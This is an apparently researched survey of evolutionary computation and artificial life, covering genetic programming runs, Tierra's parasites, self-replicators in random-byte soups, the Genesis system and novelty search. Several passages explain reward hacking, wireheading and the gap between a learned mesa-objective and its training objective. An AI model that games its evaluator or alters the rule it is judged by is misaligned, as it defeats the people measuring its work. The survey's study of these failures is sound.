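# Evolving Agents That Set Their Own Objectives, and the Computational Loopholes They Find

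## Genetic programming, fitness and three meanings of "its own objective"

Genetic programming is a method of breeding computer programs. A computer starts with a collection of random programs, runs and scores each one, and makes new programs by copying the better ones with changes. After enough rounds, a program may appear that does the desired task without anyone having written it. Engineers use the same cycle, known more generally as an evolutionary algorithm, to design lenses, robot gaits and much else.

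The scores normally come from a *fitness function*, a rule that a person writes before the run starts and that determines which programs reproduce. Researchers have asked whether an evolving agent, a program that acts in some environment, can do without this rule or supply its own. They have also asked what keeps evolved programs from satisfying an objective by looping forever, deadlocking (each part waiting for another), crashing or doing nothing. The phrase "its own objective" has several meanings, which are easier to tell apart after looking at an ordinary run, where a person sets the objective.

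### How a run works

Most genetic programming systems store a program as a tree. For the formula x + 1, the plus sign sits at the top, with x and 1 below it. A branch of one tree can replace a branch of another and the result is still a formula that a computer can evaluate, whereas random edits to source code would mostly produce text that does not compile.

Given a population of such trees, the system repeats four steps:

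1. It executes every program on a set of inputs.
2. It compares the outputs with the desired ones and turns the comparison into a single number, the program's fitness.
3. It picks parents at random, with the odds tilted towards the fitter programs.
4. It makes children. *Crossover* copies one parent and replaces a branch of the copy with a branch from the other parent. *Mutation* replaces a branch with a new random one. A few parents pass into the next generation unchanged.

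The loop ends when some program scores well enough or the allotted number of generations runs out.

*Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a tutorial on the website of Genetic Programming Inc., follows a population of four programs through one generation. The target is x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1. Programs can add, subtract, multiply and divide x and random constants. The four random starting programs amount to x + 1, x² + 1, 2 and x. The tutorial measures error as the area between a candidate's curve and the target's, which is 0.67 for x + 1 and 1.0 for x² + 1. Five sample points give the same ranking with simpler arithmetic. In the table below, the total error is the sum of the distances between a candidate's values and the target's.

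| Formula | x = −1 | x = −0.5 | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: x² + x + 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 | 3 | |
| x + 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| x² + 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 7.5 |

In a tournament of two, the system draws two candidates at random, say x + 1 and the constant 2, and the one with the lower error becomes a parent. Here that is x + 1, with an error of 2.5 against 4.5. An older scheme, roulette selection, gives every candidate a chance in proportion to its fitness, so that, as *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) explains, even poor solutions keep a small chance. If fitness is 1/(1 + error), the four candidates have chances of about 34, 30, 22 and 14 per cent, and the lowest belongs to plain x. One reason to allow this is that a program that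 does badly as a whole may contain a useful piece.

The tutorial then crosses the two best candidates. The system stores x² + 1 as x · x + 1, and crossover replaces the first x with the branch x + 1 from the other parent. The child is (x + 1) · x + 1, which multiplies out to x² + x + 1 and has an error of zero. Mutation changes the constant 2 in another program to 1, which cuts that program's error on the five points from 4.5 to 3.0. According to the tutorial, the example is contrived. Real populations contain thousands or millions of programs, crossover makes up about 90 per cent of the operations, and success after one generation is very unusual.

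*Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* still describes genetic programming as the main practical method for finding a formula that fits data. The editing of formulas has become less random, however. *GESR* (2026) describes a system in which one trained neural network uses the data and both parent formulas to predict which branches are worth exchanging, while another guides mutation. The system then tunes the constants, measures how well each new formula fits, and still uses a written score to select which formulas survive.

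### The score and the task

According to the tutorial, the fitness measure is there "to specify what the human wants". It does so only approximately. Take the formula

x² + x + 1 + 100 · x(x² − 1)(x² − 0.25).

The added term is zero at all five sample points, so the formula has a total error of zero, the same as the correct formula. At x = 0.75, however, it gives about −7.9, while the target is about 2.3. Genetic programming is unlikely to find this particular formula, but the score would not penalize it. Adding sample points does not fully solve the problem, because for any finite set of points there is another wrong formula that passes through all of them.

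The *evaluator* is whatever produces the score, such as a few data points, a suite of tests, a physics simulator or another program. The *intended task* is what the designer wants done, whether or not the evaluator captures it. A *degenerate solution* is a candidate that meets the stated objective without doing the intended task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) mentions a program that was supposed to sort lists but always returned an empty one. It passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

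*Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, means raising the measured score by exploiting a flaw in the measure. Some writers, including Lehman and colleagues, use "wireheading" as another name for it. In a narrower and more useful sense, wireheading means only gaining reward by altering the reward signal or the scoring rule itself. The empty list is reward hacking but not wireheading in this sense, because the tests did not change.

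Lehman and colleagues suspect that the most common surprise in their field comes from researchers selecting for something other than what they intended. Part of their explanation is that a loophole is often easier to reach than the real solution. Selection acts on whatever variation appears, and a short program that exploits a flaw in the tests will usually appear before a long one that solves the problem.

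The tutorial's formulas contain no loops, and their division operator returns 1 when the divisor is zero, so every candidate finishes without crashing. In a richer programming language that allows loops, some candidates will never return an answer, and the evaluator needs a rule for scoring them.

### Selection that nobody wrote down

Evolution does not require this machinery. Lehman and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that evolution occurs wherever there is replication, variation (mutation) and differential fitness (competition). Genetic programming meets these conditions by copying trees, editing the copies and ranking the results. But the third condition requires only that some variants leave more copies than others, whether or not anyone has written down a definition of fitness.

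Evolution may not need all three of Dennett's conditions. *From Survivors to Replicators* presents simple simulations in which natural selection takes place among entities that neither reproduce nor inherit anything. Dennett's list is still a good working guide for programs that copy themselves with errors.

Lehman and colleagues compare the two ways of meeting the third condition to two kinds of selection in biology. A horse breeder who mates the fastest animals applies a human goal, and a fitness function automates the breeder's choice. Natural selection has no breeder. Its digital counterpart is a world in which programs compete for limited memory or processor time, and those that get enough survive and multiply. *Implicit fitness* refers to differences in survival and copying that arise in this way from the rules of a world, without a written score. The digital organisms of artificial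 life research, which studies lifelike processes in software and other media, mostly evolve under implicit fitness.

Implicit fitness also affects runs that have a written score, so a fitness function never fully describes what a run selects for. Populations in genetic programming tend to fill with longer and longer programs, much of whose code has no effect, which researchers call bloat. Lehman and colleagues trace it to the damage that crossover and mutation do. Most random edits make a working program worse, but an edit to useless code changes nothing. Programs padded with useless code are therefore more likely to have children as good as themselves, and the padding spreads even though the fitness function doesn't reward it.

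Worlds without a written score are the usual setting for *open-ended evolution*, which has no final target and keeps producing new kinds of things. Removing the target is much easier than keeping the novelty going. In *Creativity in Evolution*, Taylor ties the term to the continuing appearance of new, adaptively successful individuals, and doubts whether any existing system can sustain this indefinitely. The doubt remained about fifteen years later, when Taylor (2014) reported in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* that such systems tend to show an initial burst of activity and then reach a near-stable state in which nothing qualitatively new appears.

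### What selects an agent, what it pursues and what its designer wants

A formula such as x + 1 can score well or badly, but it has no goal. An agent, however, may contain a goal or reward signal of its own and use it to choose actions. This is the agent's *internal objective*, and it may differ from the rule that selected the agent.

An animal's internal objective can differ from the rule that selects it. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, but a foraging animal seeks more immediate things, such as sweetness. Reed and McDaniel (2006), in *The Human Sweet Tooth*, give the usual explanation that a sweet taste signals calories and that sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous. Animals that sought sweetness therefore tended to eat well, and for most of evolutionary history the internal objective was consistent with the selection rule. This changed when people began to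 manufacture sweet things. Antifreeze containing ethylene glycol is both sweet and toxic, and Reed and McDaniel note that it causes a large proportion of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs. Artificial sweeteners are a milder case, since they provide the taste without the calories (*Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis*, 2025). In both cases the animal continues to seek sweetness after it has stopped being a good guide to food.

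Nature has no designer, so this example lacks an intended task, but animal breeding has one. A breeder might want horses that win long races but select those with the best times over a short sprint. The intended task is winning long races, and the selection rule is sprint time. The horse's internal objective is different from both. It may run because it is afraid or because it wants to stay with the other horses.

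Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) draw the same distinctions for machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They use "base objective" for the criterion that selects a system during training and "mesa-objective" for the criterion the system itself uses to search among possible outputs. In their terms, the outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the designer's intention and the base objective, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. They too use evolution as an illustration, noting that people often decide not to have children, but they warn that the analogy would not hold up under close examination.

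Their most useful example is a smaller one, in which an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent that pursues doors and an agent that pursues red things will behave and score identically. The difference shows only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. A good score is therefore weak evidence about an agent's internal objective, and it is weakest when the tests resemble the conditions under which the agent was selected.

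A system can also succeed without having an internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, not because it is trying to. Many evolved programs are similar, so behaviour that achieves something is not enough to show that a program has a goal.

A difference between an agent's goal and its designer's is not always a defect. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish between the reward an agent learns from and the fitness function used to evaluate it, and look for the reward that produces the highest fitness. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that an agent with limited computing power may serve its designer better by pursuing a goal other than the designer's.

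### Three readings of the question

Whether an evolving agent can set its own objective is, then, at least three questions.

One proposal is to remove the written fitness function and let survival in some world do the selecting. Taylor quotes the ecologist Thomas Ray, who built a well-known world of self-copying programs and objected that organisms under artificial selection "are not free to invent their own fitness functions". Whoever builds such a world still decides its resources and how programs can interact, so the designer keeps some influence.

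A person can write the fitness function but leave the agent's goal to evolve. Internal objectives then vary across agents, and selection keeps the objectives of the agents that score well. The agent's goal is its own in the sense that nobody specified it, but it persists only as long as it helps the agent score well on a fitness function someone else chose.

In the most literal sense, an agent sets its own objective when it can **alter the rule by which it is judged**, which puts the evaluator within its reach. Lehman and colleagues describe a related experiment that gives some reason for caution. Researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, expecting better results, but the populations turned mutation off. Because most mutations are harmful, this helped in the short run, but it also stopped further adaptation. The organisms controlled only one setting and not the score,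 yet selection still favoured the use of that setting that brought the quickest benefit.

The answers may differ, because each arrangement can exist without the others. A world of self-copying programs has no scoring rule to alter, and the programs may have no goals. An agent with an evolved goal can be subject to a fitness function that it cannot change. An agent that can edit its own evaluator may have started with a goal that a person wrote.

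## Evolution with no written fitness function

The most direct way to stop a designer from setting the objective is to remove the fitness function and let programs compete to copy themselves. In 1991, Ray showed that evolution continues without a fitness function in Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that he started with a hand-written one. Later experiments started without a hand-written program. It is harder to determine how much of the designer's influence is removed along with the fitness function.

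### Implicit fitness and hidden scores

*Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) divides any evolutionary process into three parts. Generation turns a genetic description into an individual that behaves. Evaluation determines how long each individual lives and how often it reproduces, if at all. Reproduction makes copies with variation. Each part is extrinsic if the designer has hard-coded a special mechanism that acts on the individuals, or intrinsic if it results from the general rules of the world or from the individuals themselves.

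A tournament in genetic programming is an extrinsic evaluation, because the software compares two programs' errors and picks a parent. If a program instead copies itself, but so slowly that its neighbours fill the memory first, it leaves no descendants even though no part of the software has compared it with anything.

When evaluation is intrinsic in this sense, a program's fitness is implicit. It is the number of copies the program tends to leave in a particular world, among particular neighbours. An observer can count the copies afterwards, but the software never calculates that number and nothing in the run depends on it. With a fitness function, the software calculates a score first and copies programs according to it. Fitness is also implicit where selection depends only on persistence, as in the assembly process that *How Information Evolves* (2026) describes.

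A hidden score is a rule that measures some property of a candidate and adjusts its chances of reproducing accordingly, whatever the rule is called. The property doesn't have to be one that anybody wants. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) discusses Hash Chemistry, a model that takes its fitness values from a hash function, a standard routine that turns data into an effectively arbitrary number. Nobody has a use for organisms with high hash values, but the fitness is still extrinsic. The rule doesn't have to do the copying either. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026), programs must copy themselves, but those that solve a polynomial get more opportunities to do so.

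A reasonable test for a written fitness function, then, is whether the software compares candidates on some property and acts on the result. A memory limit is not a fitness function by this test. It may favour short programs, but it applies to all programs and doesn't rank them. Some rules, including one in Tierra, are harder to classify.

### How Tierra works

Tierra is a virtual computer, a program that imitates a machine with its own language. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) gives two main reasons for not using a real machine's language: evolving machine code might become a virus that is hard to eradicate, and ordinary machine code is brittle, so almost any random change breaks the program.

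Tierra's language has only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. To jump to another piece of code, a program gives a short pattern made from two kinds of do-nothing instruction, and the system searches outwards in memory for the nearest complementary pattern. A program can therefore find code without knowing its exact location.

The memory, which Ray calls the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. Ray placed a single hand-written program in it, the *ancestor*, which is 80 instructions long and does nothing except reproduce:

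1. It finds the markers at its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its size.
2. It requests a free block of memory of that size.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy a processor of its own.
5. It goes back to step 2, and repeats the cycle indefinitely.

The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813. The operating system has a *slicer*, which gives each program in turn a short burst of processor time, and a *reaper*, which begins to remove programs when the memory is about 80 per cent full. The reaper keeps all programs in a queue, with newborn ones at the bottom, and always removes the one at the top. A program that executes an instruction incorrectly moves up one place, unless the program ahead of it has made more errors. Success at either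 of two difficult instructions can move it back down. The reaper therefore tends to remove old and faulty programs first.

The system mutates programs by flipping random bits throughout the soup. It flips bits at a higher rate during copying, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and it executes some instructions with small errors. A program can write only in its own blocks of memory, but it can read and execute code anywhere.

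Most of this involves no judgement about which programs are good. The reaper is the borderline case, because it compares programs by their errors and acts on the result. But this comparison only separates programs that run cleanly from programs that don't. Among those that run cleanly, the reaper mostly goes by age.

### What evolved in Tierra

After about 400,000 executed instructions, the ancestor has roughly 375 descendants, which fill the soup to the reaper's threshold. From then on, programs that copy themselves faster tend to displace slower ones. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that runs favouring small programs produced a 22-instruction replicator that copies itself in 146 processor cycles, 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor. A designer might have predicted from the rules that copying would get faster, since processor time is the scarce resource.

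Parasites were less predictable, though they usually appeared within the first few million instructions. Ray shows how a single flipped bit can produce one. The ancestor's copying routine begins with the marker 1100. Changing the third digit gives 1110, the marker for the end of the program. A mutant with this change measures itself from its true beginning to the false end and gets a size of 45 instead of 80. Its offspring is 45 instructions long and has no copying routine.

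This shorter program cannot reproduce on its own. But when it calls for a copying routine, the system looks for the marker in the surrounding memory, generally up to 200 to 400 instructions away. If a complete program lies within that range, the parasite's processor runs the neighbour's routine and copies the parasite. The host loses nothing directly, but the parasite has a competitive advantage because it is shorter and quicker to copy. As hosts become scarce, more of the parasites' searches fail. Each failure counts as an error and moves the parasite towards the top of the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles, like those of predators and prey.

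Other kinds of program followed. Some 79-instruction programs resisted the parasite, and a 51-instruction parasite could live alongside them. *Hyper-parasites* had an altered copying routine that never handed control back, so a parasite's processor ended up copying the hyper-parasite. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Later came 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only next to others of their kind, and then a 27-instruction program that sat between them and captured control as it passed from one to the next.

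### Ray's claim about fitness functions

In most evolutionary simulations, the simulator copies the individuals, so it must also contain a rule for choosing which ones to copy. Ray argues that this limits what can evolve, and that such artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection. If organisms copy themselves, no such rule is necessary, and Ray thinks they need this freedom to "invent their own fitness functions".

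The verb is misleading if it suggests that a program considers possible standards and adopts one, because a Tierran program contains no representation of fitness. Ray also concedes that, in living systems, fitness always reduces to leaving more genes than others do, which is nearly a tautology. But the features that help a program leave more copies change. At first, given the slicer and the reaper, only efficient copying helps. Once parasites exist, resistance to them helps too, and once resistance is common, so does a way around it.

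Ray's experiments support this reading. The 45-instruction parasite and the ancestor can coexist indefinitely. If the same parasite starts between two resistant 79-instruction programs, it reproduces a little and then quickly dies out. The parasite's code and the rules of the world are the same in both cases, but its fitness depends on its neighbours.

Parasites also affected how many kinds of program could persist. Ray started a community with 20 sizes of host and switched mutation off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When Ray repeated the run with one type of parasite added, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite. This was a single comparison, but it illustrates how a population can change the selection acting on its own members.

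### Replicators from random bytes

Tierra starts with a program that already reproduces, so one could object that Ray removed the score but put the objective into this ancestor, which was built only to copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the ancestor was necessary. Most of its experiments use a soup of 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes.

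Their main language, BFF, extends a deliberately minimal language called Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and almost all the others do nothing when executed. Instructions and data share the same tape, so a running program can overwrite itself or whatever lies next to it. In each round, or *epoch*, the system does the following:

1. It picks programs at random, in pairs, and joins each pair end to end to make a tape of 128 bytes.
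2. It runs the tape from the first byte until the program stops or has read 2¹³ (8,192) characters.
3. It cuts the tape in half and returns both halves to the soup, including any changes.

The system also mutates a small fraction of bytes at random. It has no reaper and never adds or removes a program. A program disappears only when its bytes change, usually because a program has written over them.

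A replicator in this world is a short loop that copies one byte, moves its reading and writing positions in opposite directions, and jumps back to the start. In the example that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues trace, this produces a reversed copy, but the replicator is a palindrome, so the copy works as well as the original. The loop never reaches an exit and runs until the step limit stops it. An endless loop would normally be a bug, but this one does the replicator no harm because the neighbouring program has already become another replicator by the time the limit is reached.

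To detect a takeover, the researchers measured how well the soup compressed, since a soup full of copies contains a great deal of repetition. Replicators took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then ran several controls to find out where the replicators came from:

- In runs of only 128 epochs, a takeover happened 3 times in 1,000, so replicators were rarely present at the start.
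- With one hand-written replicator added at the start, 22 per cent of such short runs ended in a takeover. Most lone replicators evidently perish before they can spread.
- Without random mutation, takeovers were about as frequent as before. With a fixed sequence of pairings as well, they occurred in roughly half of the long runs.

The researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another, and less because of random starting material or random mutation.

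### What interaction contributes

The 2024 experiments could detect a replicator only after it had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a group that includes two of the earlier researchers, built a detector for individual replicators in *BFF*. The detector runs a program next to random bytes, then runs the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and continues for five steps. It repeats this chain with different random bytes and counts how many of the 64 positions are copied reliably. A program that scores 48 or more counts as a replicator.

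Knierim and colleagues used this detector to compare the soup with the much simpler method of generating random programs and checking each one. They compared the average number of programs tested before the first replicator appeared.

| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Soup with interacting pairs | 5 million |
| Random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, using the byte frequencies that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
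| Random programs, about half of whose bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

The soup needed about a sixth as many programs as uniform random sampling, but about 50 times as many as sampling from the best distribution. Much of the difference comes from the rarity of instructions. Only ten of the 256 byte values are instructions, so a uniformly random 64-byte program contains only two or three. The byte value 64 helps because it makes the reading and writing positions more likely to start exactly one program length apart, which is the right spacing for a copy.

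The comparison somewhat favours random sampling, because a person who knew the language chose the best distribution, and because sampling replaces all 64 bytes each time, whereas an interaction in the soup changes only 1 or 2 per cent of them before a takeover. Knierim and colleagues therefore also tested random mutation at those rates. With the best distribution, mutation needed 990,000 programs at 1 per cent and 520,000 at 2 per cent, fewer than the soup's 5 million. With the byte frequencies that the soup itself produces, it needed more, 19 million and 10 million. Interaction is therefore not an unusually powerful way to find replicators, but it may still contribute something.

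They do weaken the 2024 account of where replicators come from. That study used short runs to compare a long period of interaction against a single batch of random programs, but the relevant comparison was with continually drawing new random programs. At one replicator per 29 million uniformly random programs, only about one soup in 220 would contain a replicator at the start. That roughly agrees with the rarity of early takeovers, although the two studies used slightly different versions of the language. At the same rate, a steady supply of random programs would eventually produce a replicator.

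The central result of the 2024 study still holds: replicators appear without a fitness score or a hand-written ancestor, and they are easier to find than the original experiments suggested. They can spread only if programs interact, however. In another experiment, Knierim and colleagues cancelled interactions that combined copied fragments beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators continued to appear, but they no longer took over the soup.

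### A world with no score but several criteria

*Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system meant to keep evolution going after "complete fitness removal". The system is a harder case than Tierra or the soup because its software does compare the agents.

Each agent in Genesis has a metabolic cost that rises with the length of its genome, and a gatekeeper enforces hard limits on resources. The system then picks survivors by *Pareto dominance* on three axes: energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stability of interactions. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. For example, an agent that scores 5, 4 and 3 dominates one that scores 5, 2 and 3. If the second agent scored 2, 6 and 3 instead, neither would dominate, because each would be better on one axis. The system never adds up the scores to break such a tie.

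Two more mechanisms regulate the population. One adjusts the severity of the constraints to keep the population's viability between 70 and 90 per cent. The other keeps an archive of varied genomes, cuts back dominant lineages, and reintroduces archived genomes when novelty falls too low.

Sharma ran Genesis 12 times for 10,000 generations, gradually removing an external fitness score. A run counted as active if at least a tenth of the changes to genomes typically lasted longer than 500 generations. Seven of the 12 runs met this standard once the score was gone, and Genesis did significantly better than four comparison methods, including random search. But complexity, which Sharma estimated from how well the agents' expressed traits compressed, levelled off between 140 and 155 in every successful run. In a second experiment, agents could also leave a lasting chemical in their surroundings.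 Complexity did not grow there either, and agents whose chemical had no effect on the environment did just as well.

Genesis has no fitness function if the term means a single number, but it does have a written standard. Its evaluation is extrinsic in Taylor's sense, because the software measures the agents on axes that Sharma chose, compares them by Pareto dominance, and selects which survive. Engineers commonly use Pareto dominance in multi-objective optimization to pursue several written goals without combining them into one.

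Its activity also depends heavily on the regulators. Without either one, the failure rate rose from 41.7 per cent to over 90 per cent. The population receives archived genomes whenever novelty runs low, so it is not maintaining its novelty unaided.

The study is also very small. Seven of its 12 runs succeeded, and Sharma gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 30.2 to 82.5 per cent for the success rate. The result shows that a population can remain active in this way, but gives little evidence of how reliably it does so.

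### From writing the score to writing the world

Genesis is an easy target for the objection that the designer is still doing the selecting. A more general version applies to Tierra and the soup as well, and it has three premises:

1. Evolution does not need a written score.
2. Without one, what gets copied still depends on the instruction set, the rules for using memory, and the rules for removing programs.
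3. People wrote those rules.

Deleting the fitness function therefore moves the design from the score to the rules of the world. Tierra and the soup support the first premise, and the third is true of these systems, so the argument depends mainly on the second, for which there is good evidence.

The slicer is the clearest example. Ray could make the length of each time slice proportional to a program's size raised to some power. A power of one favours no particular size, a lower power favours small programs, and a higher power favours large ones. Runs that favoured small programs ended with replicators of 22 to 30 instructions, while one run that favoured large programs produced genomes of more than 23,000. A researcher who adjusted this setting until the desired kind of program appeared would be using it as a crude fitness function.

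The instruction set matters just as much. In experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, none of which used a written score, it largely determined whether replicators appeared at all. One language they tried, SUBLEQ, has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and may then jump. The shortest replicator they could write in it was 60 bytes, and they wrote a 25-byte one in a modified version. These replicators often took over when placed in a soup, but none arose from random programs in billions of executions. In a variant of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run.

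Thearling and Ray (1994), in *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, saw similar effects when they let Tierran programs use several processors at once. They started with a hand-written program that used two. With the original instruction set plus instructions for splitting and rejoining processors, evolution made this program more efficient but never added a third processor. After they introduced four more instructions that made it easier to divide the work, programs with four processors evolved and reproduced about 30 per cent faster. The number of processors stopped at four because the scheduler penalized each split. When Thearling and Ray removed that penalty, programs soon evolved to use up to 16 processors, the maximum the system allowed.

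The same project shows that the person who writes a rule may not know what it rewards. In an early version, a program that split its processor kept its unused time for later. Programs evolved that immediately split into eight processors, each of which finished off a copy that the previous one had made. Copying an entire program appeared to take two clock cycles, which should have been impossible. Thearling and Ray treated this as a bug and changed the scheduler, although the world's rules allowed the behavior and it produced more copies.

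### Ray's reply and Taylor's qualification

Ray accepts that the designer sets the physical rules. In *Tierra*, Ray (1996) describes the ability to replicate as the only clearly defined fitness criterion the system imposes. The reply to the argument from design is that these rules account for only the first part of what happens. Ray points out that Tierra's physical environment is very simple, with uniform memory and processor time that the slicer hands out fairly evenly. By itself, this environment should favour only faster copying. Much of the evolution Ray observed consisted of programs adapting to one another, and each new way of exploiting other programs created pressure for a defence.

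Writing the rules of a world gives a designer less control than writing a fitness function, which specifies which outcomes are better. The rules only limit what can happen and make some outcomes more likely. Parasites could not have evolved without Ray's rule that lets programs execute each other's code, but the rule does not mention parasites, and Ray did not have to want or foresee them.

The reply does not show that the supply of new pressures is unlimited. Taylor argues that self-reproduction alone cannot produce what Ray claims. Organisms can find new ways to exploit each other only if new forms of interaction can evolve, and a world can have self-reproduction without that. A Tierran program can search for code in a neighbour, read it and execute it. Parasites, resistance and hyper-parasites are all variations on those abilities. A program cannot take instructions away from a neighbour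 to build its own offspring, because copying creates new instructions from nothing. Programs therefore never compete for building materials, although such competition drives much of biological evolution.

Tierra also reached the stasis that Taylor reports in such worlds. Each run ended with only neutral variations, which did not affect reproduction. This fits the view that interactions create new selection pressures until the population has used up the kinds of interaction the designer made possible.

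Some researchers argue that a programmer will always have to design part of the reproductive process in advance. Taylor replies that the size of this part depends on how a world separates organisms from their environment. In Tierra, a program must copy its own instructions, but the system gives each new program its registers and the rest of its processor. Programs do not build these parts, so they cannot evolve better ones. The 2024 soup leaves more to the programs, because a program carries only a string of bytes from one encounter to the next, and other programs can overwrite those bytes. People still chose the length of the tape, how programs meet, and what each byte does.

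Giving evolution more freedom also makes the results less useful to the designer. Ray described Tierra's programs as "wild" algorithms that do no useful work, and proposed giving processor time to programs that performed some task well. This approach, which Ray called artificial selection, would reintroduce a written score.

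## Getting useful results from evolution without a target

Ray's proposal to reward Tierra's programs for useful tasks would bring back a written score. Others have tried to get results people want while giving evolution little or no target.

An *objective* describes the result a person wants, and a score based on it measures how close each candidate has come. A *criterion* is any rule or judgement that affects which candidates reproduce. Selection can follow a criterion without an objective. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) gives the example of Picbreeder, in which a community of users breeds images by choosing which ones reproduce, though nobody has specified a final image.

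### How a correct score can mislead a search

Suppose a robot must reach a goal in a maze and scores higher the closer it ends to the goal. If a dead end stops just short of the goal, robots that drive into it score well. The open route first leads away from the goal, so robots that begin to follow it score worse, and selection removes them.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such a problem *deceptive*, meaning that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score is unlikely to reach the objective in a reasonable time. Deception is different from reward hacking. A robot that reached the goal would get the highest score, but the score misranks the intermediate candidates.

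Lehman and Stanley compare pursuing an ambitious objective to escaping a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person pulls their fingers apart. The person must first push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards. Lehman and Stanley call the intermediate forms that lead to a solution *stepping stones*, and argue that the more ambitious the objective, the harder it is to write a score that rewards its stepping stones.

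### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the objective and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones:

1. A person chooses a behaviour measure, which describes what a candidate did as a list of numbers. For the maze, it is the robot's final position.
2. The system runs each candidate and records its behaviour.
3. It finds the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past ones, and calculates the average distance to them.
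4. It picks the candidates with the highest averages as parents, and adds any sufficiently novel behaviour to the archive.

For a behaviour x, the novelty score is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours and "dist" is a measure of difference that suits the domain. If k is 3 and the distances are 1, 2 and 6, the novelty is 3. A robot in a crowded corner, with distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, gets only 0.2.

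Novelty search is better than trying every possible program because a great many programs behave alike. There are far fewer behaviours than programs, and the search soon runs out of simple ones. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a two-legged robot learning to walk. The first controllers all fall over, and a score for distance favours whichever falls the farthest. Novelty search favours new ways of falling until those are used up, after which a robot can do something new only by staying upright for longer.

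Lehman and Stanley tested the method on two mazes. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot and changed only the rule for selecting parents. They ran each rule 40 times per maze and evaluated up to 250,000 robots in each run.

| Parents selected for | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
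| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. Novelty search also did better with the two-legged robot. Over 50 runs, its best walkers covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when selection rewarded distance.

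Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive, so these results do not show how often objectives mislead a search in general. They also warn against concluding that novelty search is better overall. The hard maze does show that a search can reach an objective more reliably when the objective has no effect on selection.

These experiments still used the objective, but only to decide when to stop the search. The software checked whether each robot had reached the goal. Without this check, the search could have gone on indefinitely, producing robots that ended in slightly different places. Lehman and Stanley concede that a human observer would find most of those robots underwhelming.

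### The choice of behaviour measure

The behaviour measure also depends on a person's knowledge of the task. Lehman and Stanley chose the final position because the task was to reach a place, and they say that the measure, like a fitness function, "must be fitted to the domain". *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) advises experimenters to build the measure from aspects of behaviour they consider relevant to the task. According to *Agent Spaces* (2021), the practitioner's beliefs therefore affect both what novelty search explores and the reward it finally achieves.

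Lehman and Stanley varied the measure in the hard maze to see how much it mattered:

- **More detail.** They recorded the robot's position at up to 200 moments, which gave 400 numbers. Performance did not drop significantly.
- **Less detail.** They divided the maze into 16 squares and treated all positions within a square as the same. The search took about three times as many evaluations, but still solved the maze consistently.
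- **The old score.** They described each behaviour only by its distance from the goal. Novelty search then solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Robots on opposite sides of the goal could now count as identical, which hid some of the stepping stones.

The success of novelty search also depends on the environment. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection for closeness to the goal in 2 of 100. Robots could now count as novel by wandering into empty space in new directions, without learning anything about the maze.

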